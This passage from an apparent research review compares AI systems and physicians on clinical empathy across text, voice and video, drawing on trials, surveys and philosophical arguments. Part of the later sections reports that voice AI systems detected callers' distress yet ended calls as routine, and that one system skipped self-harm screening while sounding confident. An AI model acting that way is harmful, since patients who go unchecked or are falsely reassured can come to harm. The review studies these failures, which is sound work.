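of the accuracy above chance that people had with the full video. For those who only heard the sound, the figure is 0.97. When the task was to guess feelings, it is 0.63 for the transcript and 0.85 for the sound. Each group had only 11 to 24 people, so these shares are rough. They suggest that words carry more than half of the useful information, that the voice adds a good deal, and that the face adds little unless people are looking for feelings.

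In *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2009), people described emotional events from their own lives, which is closer to what patients do than arguing about films. What viewers heard, especially the words, again mattered most for judging the speakers' emotions.

Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, concluded from five experiments that people judge emotions better when they hear a voice without seeing the face. If so, a telephone call might even help a doctor understand a patient. But the advantage depends on how accuracy is measured. In three of the experiments, Kraus also compared each guesser's overall pattern of emotion ratings with the other person's own ratings, and found no significant difference between voice alone and voice with picture. A reanalysis of all five experiments, *Voice-only does not meaningfully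 improve detection of emotions* (2018), found the advantage too small to matter in practice.

Even so, people who could not see a face did about as well as those who could. This is encouraging for telephone consultations, but the finding doesn't apply to typed ones, which also remove the voice.

A transcript differs somewhat from a written message, though. The students in Hall and Schmid Mast's films were speaking to someone in the room and had no reason to spell out their feelings. A patient who types to a doctor knows the doctor can't hear a shaky voice, so may write "I'm scared." Another patient might not mention the fear, and then the doctor has no cue to it.

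Clinicians may be able to learn to read faces better. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a September 2026 review, includes a randomized trial of a short course on the neuroscience of empathy. The trained group improved more than the control group at recognizing emotions in faces, and its patients' scores on the CARE questionnaire rose by 2.2 points relative to the control group, about 5% of the questionnaire's range. The course also taught other things, so better face-reading may not explain the difference in scores.

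### The effect of the relationship on health

Patients may enjoy seeing a warm doctor without getting any healthier. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014) reviews randomized trials that changed how clinicians dealt with patients and then measured health outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or pain. It excludes trials that measured only satisfaction and trials in which one group had longer appointments.

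Thirteen trials qualified, with an average benefit of 0.11 standard deviations (P = .02). The chance that a random patient whose clinician received the training does better than a random patient from the comparison group is

Φ(0.11/√2) ≈ 0.53

where 0.50 would mean no effect. The same calculation gave 0.73 for the chance that a rater scores an AI's reply above a human's, so even large differences in empathy ratings could go with small differences in health.

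Kelley and colleagues defend the importance of small effects by pointing out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks is only 0.06 on this scale. The comparison is a little generous because heart attacks are rare, and a treatment for a rare event has a small standardized difference even if it prevents a good share of cases.

The relationship may not account for all of the 0.11 either. Eight of the trials added extras such as leaflets, coaching for patients or performance reports for doctors, and only five tested the relationship by itself. On the other hand, most comparison groups received ordinary care. If many of their clinicians were already kind, the trials understate the difference between a good relationship and a bad one.

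A 2018 systematic review of seven trials of empathic care found a slightly larger benefit of 0.18 (0.03 to 0.32). *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* (Smith, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) examined what the clinicians in these trials had learned to do. In the table, positive numbers mean patients of the more empathic clinicians did better.

| Patients | Clinicians | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
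| Irritable bowel syndrome | Acupuncturists giving sham treatment | 0.52 |
| General practice | General practitioners | 0.35 |
| Osteoarthritis | General practitioners | 0.19 |
| Cancer patients receiving bad news | Oncologists | 0.16 |
| Nursing staff with back pain | Interviewers with a psychology background | 0.13 |
| Awaiting a gynaecological procedure | Anaesthetists | 0.02 |
| Pain, real or placebo acupuncture | Physiotherapists, nurses and acupuncturists | −0.16 |

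The two largest figures don't clearly show that empathy improves health. The comparison group's first consultation in the bowel trial lasted less than five minutes, so the empathic group also had more of the practitioner's time. The general practice trial measured satisfaction rather than health. The anaesthetists also had five extra minutes, but there was almost no benefit. Without the two trials that gave extra time, the simple average falls from 0.17 to 0.13, close to Kelley and colleagues' result. The two reviews share at least one trial, on osteoarthritis, so they aren't fully independent.

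It is unclear how much of this small benefit words alone could provide. The most common lesson, taught in five of the seven trials, was to explain the treatment, which a doctor can do in writing. Four trials taught general empathic responses, such as showing the patient that you believe the pain is real. Four taught a friendly manner, and four taught nonverbal behaviour such as nodding and leaning forward. The two trials with the largest effects both included a friendly manner, nonverbal behaviour and active listening. Smith and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this overlap, because the trials differed in many other ways and their reports often described the training poorly.

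Older trials have the same problem. *Healing in a Social Context* describes a 2001 review of 25 trials, none of which changed only the emotional side of care. Four combined warmth with information, and their results suggested that patients did better when they received information in a warm, accepting way than in a neutral way.

The effect of encouragement depends partly on its wording. In *Positive messages in healthcare consultations*, Howick, Lyness and Albury (2020) analysed trials in which clinicians led patients to expect improvement. The message named a specific benefit in 18 trials and was personal to the patient in 15, and a letter could do both. But clinicians also tended to deliver these messages with confidence, and a confident voice may be part of what convinces people.

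To separate the effect of words from that of manner, researchers would have to say the same words to two groups of patients, warmly to one and flatly to the other, and then compare the groups' health. None of the seven empathy trials did this, so words could account for anything from a small part to nearly all of the benefit.

### Consultations by telephone and in writing

About 30% of general practice consultations in the UK are now by telephone, up from 10% before the pandemic. Sweeney, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, used a 2018 postal survey of Scottish patients to check whether the CARE measure still works when patients can't see the doctor. Of these patients, 369 had spoken to their doctor by telephone and 654 had seen their doctor in person.

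Patients' ratings of their doctor's empathy were about as strongly related to their outcomes after telephone calls as after in-person visits. Compared with patients who gave low ratings, those who gave high ratings had 5.7 times the odds of reporting better symptoms after a call and 4.3 times the odds after a visit, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. In both groups, patients who gave high ratings also felt more able to manage their health and were much more satisfied.

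These odds ratios are much larger than the effects in the trials. A standard formula converts the telephone figure into a standardized difference:

ln(5.68) × √3/π ≈ 0.96

That is between five and nine times the benefit in the randomized trials. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the highest- and lowest-scoring thirds of consultations probably differ far more in empathy than trained and untrained doctors do. But patients rated their doctor and their own recovery on the same form, up to a month after the consultation, and those who felt better may have remembered their doctor as kinder. Only 17% of those who received the survey returned it.

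Among patients who consulted by telephone, 13.8% marked the question about whether the doctor was "really listening" as not applicable, compared with 0.8% of those seen in person. Sweeney and colleagues suggest that telephone patients either took listening for granted or couldn't judge it without seeing the doctor. A patient in the room can see the doctor nod, or type while the patient is talking.

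The study tested whether empathy matters as much by telephone as in person, not whether patients receive as much of it. Sweeney and colleagues cite other research that found lower satisfaction and a higher risk of diagnostic error in telephone consultations. In the Scottish survey, patients also discussed fewer problems by telephone (an average of 1.43, against 1.68 in person). Only one respondent had used video, so the survey provides no evidence about it.

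In the French trial by Lizée and colleagues, physicians accustomed to text chat also earned high ratings with text alone, so practice may make up for some of what text lacks.

Patients can also recognize an empathic consultation from a written account. *Harnessing Placebo Effects in Primary Care* reports that, during the development of a primary care training package, patients either watched films of an empathic and a neutral consultation or read about them. They much preferred the empathic one in both formats. A written account can mention a smile, so this doesn't test words alone.

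Psychotherapists also treat people through written messages, and clients can use the Working Alliance Inventory to rate their bond with the therapist. High ratings would show that people can feel close to a therapist they have never seen or heard, but not that a voice and a face add nothing to therapy, since the scripted Woebot app also earned high ratings.

For some patients, writing to a doctor has advantages over meeting in person. Someone who wants to mention heavy drinking or a sexual problem can spend an hour on the wording and doesn't have to watch the doctor's face. Survey researchers often let people answer sensitive questions on paper or on a screen for much the same reason.

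But a doctor's warmth can also encourage people to talk. In *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research*, the review that Ruben and colleagues cited, people who imagined being the patient tended to report more trust and more willingness to disclose when the clinician communicated warmly, in words or otherwise. In the interviews for *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care*, a participant who had watched a film of a friendly, respectful clinician said "you felt you could talk to her". Some patients may mention a worry only because the doctor looks up and waits, though a shy patient may find it easier to begin in writing.

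When a patient sends a message and the doctor replies in writing, the patient receives only the words. An empathy score for that reply therefore measures the care itself, rather than standing in for a meeting. The rater may still judge the reply differently than the patient does, but neither hears or sees the doctor, so the missing voice and face are not a flaw in the measurement. As more care moves into written messages, text scores become relevant to more of it.

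### Which parts of empathy need more than text

Text limits a doctor's understanding, the expression of that understanding and helpful action in different ways.

A doctor can understand a good deal from what a patient writes, but some patients are unable or unwilling to write down what is wrong. *More than Rehabilitation* describes research in which observers recognized pain from the facial expressions, posture and movement of people with cerebral palsy who could say little. Parents did this more accurately than physiotherapists. Observers needed to see the patient, but knowing the person also helped, and a stranger on a video link would not have had that knowledge. The same may apply to a confused patient, a small child, or an adult who insists that everything is fine.

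Doctors can convey understanding in words more easily than they can pick up an unspoken fear. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a 2026 study of medical advice from language models, describes doing this in text by offering explicit support and by telling patients that their feelings are understandable. Writing also removes the risk that a doctor will sound bored while saying something kind. But a doctor who writes as briefly as they speak may seem cold, because the patient can't hear a kind tone of voice.

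Voice, face and touch matter more when the patient has reason to doubt the doctor's words. In *Explicitly implicit*, an experimental study of doctors disclosing medical errors, Hannawa assumes that patients probably take much of the meaning of these conversations from the doctor's nonverbal behaviour. A written apology may be complete and well phrased, but the patient can't see whether the doctor finds it hard to make.

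A doctor can take some helpful actions in writing, such as explaining a diagnosis, agreeing a plan or arranging a test, but has to be there to examine a painful abdomen or hold a frightened person's hand.

Patients often want things that words can provide. When the developers of the primary care training package asked patients what was wrong with the empathic consultation, most of the problems they named were omissions. Patients wanted the practitioner to know about them and their condition beforehand, to acknowledge what they expected from treatment, and to give a clear explanation and a plan. A doctor who had read the patient's record could have met all of these requests in a letter. Nobody asked for more warmth, but that may be because the practitioner in the consultation was already warm.

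## Consultations by text, voice and video compared

Doctors can't use their voices in a text consultation, where an AI system doesn't need one. If both spoke to the patient, the AI's lead in written empathy might shrink, or it might persist because the AI's choice of words would stay the same. Howcroft and colleagues couldn't determine which, because none of the studies in their review compared a voice-enabled chatbot with clinicians. In 2026, Google researchers published two comparisons in which AI systems spoke with patient actors and watched them through a camera.

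Testing whether the lead carries over takes four scores: one for the AI and one for doctors, each in text and in speech.

change in the AI's lead = (AI − doctors, in text) − (AI − doctors, in speech)

A value of zero would mean that the whole lead carried over. The doctors in both main studies only spoke, so the text score for doctors has to come from the earlier AMIE simulations. In those simulations, actors and specialists rated AMIE as more empathetic than doctors who typed.

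### A study in which physicians led on empathy

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested AI co-clinician, a system with two parts. The Talker holds the conversation, while the Planner tracks the symptoms and directs what the Talker asks or examines next. The researchers compared the full system with a version that had no Planner, with OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime, and with three experienced internal medicine physicians from two American teaching hospitals.

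Ten resident physicians (doctors training in a specialty) played the patients in 20 scenarios. Each resident met all four "doctors" in random order, and a second resident repeated half of the scenarios, giving 30 visits per "doctor" and 120 in total. After each visit, the resident answered general questions, including the PACES question on empathy. The table shows the answers on a scale from 0 (the lowest rating every time) to 100 (the highest every time).

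| Criterion | Physicians | AI co-clinician | Without Planner | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 92.5 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| Addressing concerns | 92.5 | 80.8 | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| Confirming understanding | 92.5 | 64.2 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Maintaining the patient's welfare | 97.5 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Physicians scored at least as high as AI co-clinician on every general criterion. The largest gap was in asking about past illnesses (92.5 for physicians against 39.2). Empathy had one of the larger gaps, at 20 points, which corresponds to 0.8 on the original scale from 1 to 5.

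The Planner raised the score for confirming understanding by 33 points and the score for empathy by only 13. Empathy was also the only general criterion on which AI co-clinician did not significantly beat GPT-Realtime. Better clinical organization evidently made the system a more thorough interviewer but did less to make it seem empathetic to the residents.

The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, though not which AI system they were talking to otherwise. An AI-label penalty like the one in Ruben and colleagues' experiment, about 0.3 points, would explain less than half of the 0.8-point gap here. The residents may also have hesitated to rate the physicians as cold, since the physicians were senior doctors at the hospitals where the residents were training. The physicians knew that the study was comparing them with AI, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that doctors tend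 to perform better when someone is assessing them.

Agreement on empathy was moderate. For the ten scenarios that two residents played, the researchers checked whether both ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, was 0.438 for empathy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If there were no ties, two residents would put any two "doctors" in the same order

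(1 + 0.438) / 2 ≈ 72%

of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For addressing concerns, tau was −0.06, which means no agreement at all. The two residents had separate conversations, however, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between visits.

The recordings also showed that the AI's manner was a poor guide to its competence. AI co-clinician stayed professional and articulate even when it left out important questions, whereas the physicians became less fluent when they were less sure of a condition. The system did not screen properly for self-harm in a depression case, and in another case it told the patient to follow its finger, although it has no body. A patient who hears a doctor hesitate has some reason to ask for a second opinion, but would not get that warning from the AI.

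### A study in which AMIE drew level

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, by Nagda, Lee and colleagues, appeared three months later. The study used 100 new scenarios and 15 professional patient actors. In each scenario, the same actor consulted AMIE by video, AMIE by text chat and one of ten primary care physicians by video. This version of AMIE had a third part, which monitored the video and audio for signs such as a cough or a wince and kept a list of them for the rest of the conversation. Video consultations took about nine minutes with both AMIE and the physicians.

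Twenty other primary care physicians then reviewed the recordings and transcripts. They rated AMIE by video above the physicians for empathy (82 against 71 out of 100) and for fostering the relationship (80 against 69). The actors' own ratings were less favourable to AMIE:

| Actors' rating, 0 to 100 | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 76 | 70 | 69 |
| Putting the patient at ease | 84 | 76 | 82 |
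| Building rapport | 81 | 66 | 82 |
| Building a partnership | 66 | 55 | 74 |
| Interest in the patient as a person | 67 | 57 | 77 |
| Caring and commitment | 97 | 86 | 89 |
| Happy to see this doctor again | 91 | 74 | 81 |
| Felt understood through this channel | 90 | 81 | 88 |

The study's abstract reports that actors preferred physicians for rapport and partnership, but the difference in rapport was one point, and neither difference was statistically significant. AMIE's seven-point lead in empathy was not significant either. The actors' only significant preferences between AMIE by video and the physicians were for how AMIE assessed and explained their condition. The study is best read as finding no clear preference on the interpersonal questions.

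The channel made a clearer difference to AMIE's own scores. It scored significantly higher over video than over text for putting the actor at ease and for being a doctor the actor would happily see again. Actors also felt better understood over video, but the question was about "this communication method", so it partly measures how easily they could explain themselves. The difference in empathy, 76 against 70, could be due to chance.

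Although AMIE's text chats matched the physicians' video consultations on empathy, they scored much lower on rapport, partnership and interest in the person. Nagda and colleagues did not test these differences, but their confidence intervals allow a rough check. For rapport, the standard errors are about 0.046 and 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, so

0.16 / √(0.046² + 0.038²) ≈ 2.7

If rapport were the only question, a gap of 2.7 standard errors would rarely arise by chance. With more than two dozen questions, one or two such gaps are less surprising, but the gaps for partnership and interest are about as large and in the same direction. An AI that types can apparently earn the same empathy score as a doctor who speaks and still leave the patient with less sense of a relationship, which is a reason not to use the empathy question alone.

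Interviews with seven of the actors suggest what the scores reflected. They described AMIE's empathy as consistent and unhurried, while one said human doctors' empathy had peaks and valleys depending on the day. But they found conversation with AMIE awkward. One called the human doctor the gold standard because the doctor joked, had a natural rhythm and remembered things from before. The actors wanted to hear a human voice for a serious or urgent problem, though some preferred to type about sensitive subjects such as mental or reproductive health.

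### Why the two studies disagree on empathy

Both studies asked the same question about empathy and converted the answers in the same way, so their scores can be set side by side:

| Study | AI | Physicians | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 72.5 | 92.5 | −20 |
| Nagda and colleagues | 76 | 69 | 7 |

The two AI systems scored almost the same, but the physicians' scores differed by more than 23 points. Much as in the comparisons of written answers, most of the disagreement comes from the physicians' scores.

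The physicians in the first study were three teachers at academic hospitals, and those in the second were ten primary care doctors with an average of four and a half years' experience after residency. The first group may have had a better bedside manner. But the raters also differed. Residents judged their seniors in the first study, while professional actors with no such ties were the raters in the second. If the residents were generous to everyone, the first AI system would have scored lower with the actors, and the two systems would not really be equal. The studies can't separate these explanations.

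Physicians were well ahead in one study and roughly level with the AI in the other, whereas AMIE had a clear lead over doctors who typed. This is the most direct evidence so far against assuming that an advantage in written empathy will carry over to speech. It is still indirect, because the text studies used different doctors, actors and scenarios.

### A pilot with all six combinations

Before their main study, Nagda and colleagues ran a pilot comparing AMIE and physicians by text, audio and video. In each of 20 scenarios, the same actor consulted AMIE once by each channel and three different physicians, one by each channel, in random order, for a total of 120 consultations. A Gemini model read the transcripts and the diagnosis and treatment forms that AMIE and the physicians filled in, and scored them on 20-point checklists written for each case. The study reports no empathy ratings from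 the actors for this pilot. The table gives the percentage of checklist points earned.

| Score | Channel | AMIE | Physicians | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist | Text | 72.4 | 55.6 | 16.8 |
| Whole checklist | Audio | 73.7 | 66.7 | 7.0 |
| Whole checklist | Video | 79.7 | 68.9 | 10.8 |
| History taking | Text | 78.3 | 57.5 | 20.8 |
| History taking | Audio | 78.3 | 77.5 | 0.8 |
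| History taking | Video | 81.7 | 72.5 | 9.2 |
| Communication and education | Text | 95.0 | 72.5 | 22.5 |
| Communication and education | Audio | 95.0 | 70.0 | 25.0 |
| Communication and education | Video | 90.0 | 72.5 | 17.5 |

Speaking instead of typing raised the physicians' total score by 11 points and AMIE's by about 1. The physicians improved most in taking the patient's history, where they matched AMIE. This supports the suspicion that text chat had handicapped the physicians in the original AMIE study. They probably asked fewer questions because typing each one took time.

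AMIE's overall lead fell from 16.8 points in text to 7.0 in audio, but the samples are too small to be sure that the lead really shrank. If the four averages are treated as independent, the published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 6.4 points for this 9.8-point drop. The 95% range for the drop is then roughly −3 to 22 points, which includes zero.

AMIE's lead in communication and education hardly changed between text and audio. This is only weak evidence that a lead in bedside manner carries over, because the items in this category are mostly about content, such as explaining the probable cause and giving clear instructions for care at home. The judge also worked from a transcript, so it couldn't assess tone of voice. And since AMIE is built on Gemini, a Gemini judge may have favoured its style.

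### Hidden faces, awkward silences and other differences

In both main studies, the video was one-way. The physician or AI could see the patient, but the patient saw neither a physician's face nor an artificial one, so the consultation was closer to a telephone call for the patient. The researchers had the physicians turn their cameras off to keep appearance from influencing the ratings and to match the AI, which had no face.

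This probably put the physicians at a disadvantage. A doctor who could nod, smile or look concerned might have scored higher for rapport, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that not being seen may have made it harder for the physicians to build rapport and show empathy. One of their actors also found it hard to connect with a provider they couldn't see. The size of the disadvantage is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the experiments on reading other people's feelings from voice and face, because those measured understanding, not how much warmth a patient perceives.

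Delay may favour the AI in text and the doctor in speech. An actor who had used every channel thought AMIE was better by text because it answered quickly, while the physicians took a frustratingly long time to write back. In speech, AMIE's silences made some actors wonder whether the connection had failed. AMIE took an average of 2.6 seconds to respond in simulated conversations, compared with 21.4 seconds for the earlier system's design. The residents may not have waited that long, since the test ran the older design with newer models. But even a short pause can feel cold after someone has described something frightening. AMIE also can't speak while the patient is speaking, so it can't murmur encouragement during a difficult story.

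Speech also reveals whether the speaker is a machine. In a text chat, an actor may be unsure whether a person or a machine is typing, but Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's synthetic voice was audibly different from a physician's. If AMIE's lead shrinks in speech, some of the loss may therefore come from patients recognizing a machine rather than from its tone or timing. Patients may also behave differently once they know. In work by Reis and colleagues, which Nagda and colleagues cite, people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot.

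Other changes make the results hard to compare with the text simulations. The video version of AMIE ran on two Gemini 3 models, much newer than what the original used, and a better model could hide a loss caused by the switch to speech. The newer scenarios emphasized problems that an actor can demonstrate on camera, such as a stiff shoulder. The outside raters were primary care physicians instead of specialists.

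A trial that settled the matter would use the same AI and the same doctors for text, telephone and two-way video, assign patients to one of the three at random, and ask the patients themselves about empathy and rapport. It would need many doctors as well as many patients, since a few unusually warm or brusque doctors can decide the result.

### Telephone care and avatars

AI systems already call patients, but the evidence comparing them with clinicians is thin. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes a voice system from the company Hippocratic AI that goes over medicines, test results and diet with patients by telephone. After training it on conversations between nurses and patient actors, the developers had nurses rank its possible replies, first for safety and accuracy and then for qualities such as empathy and bedside manner. The developers reported that its bedside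 manner was close to that of American nurses. The company selling the system ran the comparison, so the result needs independent confirmation.

Later results from the same company come from real patients but include no comparison with clinicians. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports on calls to 11,000 patients whose mammograms were normal. Satisfaction averaged above 9 out of 10, but only 2,734 people, about a quarter, completed the conversation. Calls about abnormal results would be a much harder test of empathy.

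Patients recovering from cataract surgery had more mixed views of Dora, an automated system that telephoned them for follow-up. In *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (2025), 98 patients gave it an average score of 3.94 for ease of use but only 2.46 for being equivalent to seeing a clinician in person. The average across the whole questionnaire was 3.19. The low score for equivalence may reflect the lack of an eye examination, which can't be done by telephone, rather than a cold manner.

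Giving the AI a face has been tested even less. For *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), a Dutch university and hospital made a talking avatar that answers questions about surgery. Adults over 40 watched a film of someone using it and imagined being that patient. They rated their trust in it at 3.92 on a scale from 0 to 6, somewhat above the midpoint. The study had no film of a clinician giving the same answers, so this rating doesn't show whether the face helped.

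### Hearing distress and acting on it

A spoken consultation should also help the AI understand the patient, because a voice can reveal fear that the words conceal. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested whether voice systems use that information. They gave four commercial systems, including a newer version of GPT-Realtime, calls in which the caller's words and voice conflicted. In one, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong.

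When the caller sounded distressed, all four systems ended the call as routine in all five attempts, as they did when the caller was calm. Three of the four could reliably tell that the speaker sounded distressed when asked directly. Instructing the systems to pay attention to the voice made them mention the distress more often, but in only one of 40 further calls did a system stay on the line to check on the caller. The voices were synthetic, but human listeners heard the intended emotion every time.

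A system that remarks kindly on a patient's distress and then hangs up might earn a fair score for empathetic wording, but it would fail the part of clinical empathy that consists of acting helpfully. The experiment did not include AMIE, but Nagda and colleagues saw a related problem in their own tests, where AMIE sometimes detected a cue but did not act on it. Its performance also varied by type of cue. On short test clips, it earned 88% of the available marks for recognizing and responding to pain behaviour such as wincing, but only 29% for mood and emotional expression.

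*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) applied a similar test to more systems in September. Each of its 183 scenarios kept the words the same but changed the sound, for example to a frightened whisper, so that the right action changed too. Of 23 systems, 11 responded to the sound more than a system that only read the words would have. The leading systems were far more likely to disregard resignation or confusion they had detected than to disregard acute alarm. This is worrying for medicine, because a patient who has given up may sound flat rather than frantic.

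Hearing the patient can also introduce errors that text avoids. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) gave AI models 170 clinical cases in writing and as speech in 36 voices. Recommendations for surgery differed by up to 35% between speech and identical text, and by up to 12% between young and elderly voices. The researchers couldn't determine whether emotion in the voice changed the recommendations, because the models were poor at recognizing it.

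## Arguments over whether written words can show a clinical relationship

Someone who rates a chatbot's reply 4 out of 5 for empathy has judged a few paragraphs of text. It takes several more steps to get from that rating to a claim about the clinical relationship, and people who argue about AI empathy often dispute different ones.

### From a score to a relationship

Educational testing has a method for checking the step from a score to a broader claim. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treated validity as a property of how people interpret a score. They could interpret a score on questions about a reading passage as a measure of skill at answering such questions, reading comprehension, verbal aptitude or even intelligence. The first interpretation is easy to defend, and the broader ones need more assumptions. Kane advised writing the assumptions down and testing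 the most doubtful ones, because the weakest assumptions limit the strength of the whole argument.

Medical educators apply this method to clinical exams. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* sets out four inferences: scoring (from an observation to a score), generalisation (to performance across the test setting), extrapolation (to the real world) and implications (to a decision or action). A text score for empathy needs two extrapolations, one to other channels and one to a relationship over time, which makes five steps:

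| Step | Inference | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. To empathy in that reply | Scoring | The rater judged understanding and helpfulness | The rater rewarded length or politeness |
| 2. To other replies and raters | Generalisation | The questions, writers and raters are typical | The doctors were hurried volunteers |
| 3. To speech and meetings | Extrapolation | Whoever writes with more empathy also speaks with more | A doctor's voice and face convey what their typing doesn't |
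| 4. To a relationship over time | Extrapolation | Empathy in one reply predicts trust and continuing care | A kind stranger never writes again |
| 5. To benefit for the patient | Implications | Patients with such a relationship do better | A warm but wrong reply misleads the patient |

Kane pointed out that people can drop one part of such an argument and keep the rest. An algebra test may measure algebra well even if it is a poor guide to who is ready for a calculus course, perhaps because the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra. Similarly, readers can still have found the chatbot's replies more empathetic even if step 3 or 4 fails. But if the raters were only rewarding length, the later steps are unsupported.

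Step 1 could also lead to step 5 without step 4, because one kind reply may help a patient who has no relationship with its author. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether this is possible.

Good evidence for each step separately may still be weak evidence for the whole chain. Suppose that empathy scores correlate at 0.7 with patients' trust, and that trust correlates at 0.7 with better health. The correlation between empathy scores and health could then be anywhere in the range

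0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51

which runs from just below zero to 1. It would be 0.49 if the scores were related to health only through trust. It would be lower if whatever raised the scores also did harm in some other way, as false reassurance can. And 0.7 is a generous assumption, since even two empathy questionnaires completed by the same Brazilian patients correlated at only 0.56.

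Most of the evidence so far concerns steps 1 and 2, where it is easiest to collect. According to *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), recent claims that AI is better at empathy come from experiments in which language models replied to short emotional passages. Kane warned that researchers without guidance on what is relevant tend to choose convenient evidence, and compared them to a pilot who has lost the radio and compass but tells the passengers they are making excellent time because of a tailwind.

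### Whether a machine can empathize

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argued that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". On their account, an empathizing clinician resonates with the patient's changing emotions, which guides the clinician in imagining what the moment is like for that particular person. They credit this empathy with three benefits. Patients hint at a worry, for instance by mentioning a recurring headache in an anxious voice, and reveal more if the doctor seems to grasp its importance. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment when they trust the doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried about worrying things. Finally, patients cope better with bad news if they feel that someone is going through it with them.

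Montemayor and colleagues argue that AI can't empathize, for two main reasons. The first draws on Wittgenstein. People usually find themselves moved by someone and then imagine what that person feels, rather than observing an expression, matching it to their own past feelings and inferring what the person must feel. Montemayor and colleagues argue that AI can only make the inference. The second reason is that an empathizer's wish to help directs attention to what matters for the particular patient. They argue that AI has no such wish, so it picks out the right thing only by accident.

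"By accident" is too strong, because developers can train a system to recognize patients' worries and test how often it succeeds. A smoke alarm detects smoke by design, even though it doesn't care about fire. Current systems do fail at this, as when the voice systems detected a caller's distress and still ended the call, but their error rates could improve. Even a reliable system would not want to help anyone, and that part of the objection would remain.

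Montemayor and colleagues deny that their argument depends on consciousness, and concede that the person giving empathy needs no particular inner experience. The patient has to feel empathized with to get the clinical benefits, so whether a chatbot can provide them depends largely on the patient's experience, which researchers can study. They doubt that patients who know they are talking to an AI would benefit in the same way, but accept that this needs testing.

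Montemayor and colleagues would still object on moral grounds if the results were favourable. A patient with dementia might be comforted by a machine that they believe cares about them, but only because they are deceived. When patients know the truth, Montemayor and colleagues mainly object to the word "empathy". They would prefer a description such as "AI feedback on emotions", because they fear that health systems short of money will use the word "empathy" to lower people's expectations of human care.

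Part of this argument applies equally to doctors when they write to patients. All three benefits depend on empathy in real time, and a doctor answering a portal message in the evening can't follow the patient's changing emotions either. The doctor can still imagine what the patient is going through, but the patient sees only the resulting words. Live chat comes closer to real-time empathy, because the doctor can respond to a hint within a minute or two.

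*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 protocol for a literature review, argues that the objection that AI can't feel sets a stricter standard than healthcare usually does, since healthcare mostly defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. This answers the objection about feeling better than the one about motive, because even Hojat's definition, one of the most cognitive, includes an intention to help. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* expects AI to recognize emotions well but finds that current systems lack both shared feeling and concern for the other person's welfare.

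### Empathy as a costly choice

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, tried to explain why people value an empathetic reply less after learning that an AI wrote it. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, summarize the argument as two reasons. The first is that the reader no longer senses that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second is that human empathy is demanding and limited, so a person who offers it shows the reader that they matter. An AI gives up neither time nor emotional effort to reply.

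A small example with invented numbers shows how the second reason works. A patient thinks it equally likely that a doctor cares or doesn't care. A caring doctor writes a warm message 80% of the time, and an indifferent doctor makes the effort 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after a warm message the chance that the doctor cares is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If software then helps indifferent doctors to send warm messages as often as caring ones do, the chance that the doctor cares stays at 0.5, and the patient learns nothing about the doctor from the message. This is true however well the message is written. Doctors who write every word themselves would be affected too, if their patients couldn't tell that they had. A template, or an assistant who drafts the doctor's letters, has the same effect.

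Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. They argue that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts it, and that some people's distrust of psychologists doesn't make therapy less valuable. The parent is a weak example, since the parent really cares. The therapy example is more useful, because a treatment might help people who doubt whoever provides it.

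They also argue that attitudes can change, citing an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. People who were led to believe that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than people who were told it was manipulative or had no motives. The experiment shows that perceptions are easy to influence, but because the researchers planted the belief, the result gives patients no reason to think an AI cares about them.

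Tagesson and Stenseke dispute the argument that empathy is valued for the effort it takes. They cite research in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another social group, and they doubt that the person hugged would value the hug less on learning this. They may be right, but a hug still takes some time and a little courage. They also imagine an AI tuned to treat one person as more important than anyone else. That may appeal to users of a companion app, but patients don't expect to be a doctor's only concern, which also makes Perry's point about unique importance weaker in medicine. Someone with chest pain mainly needs the doctor to take the pain seriously.

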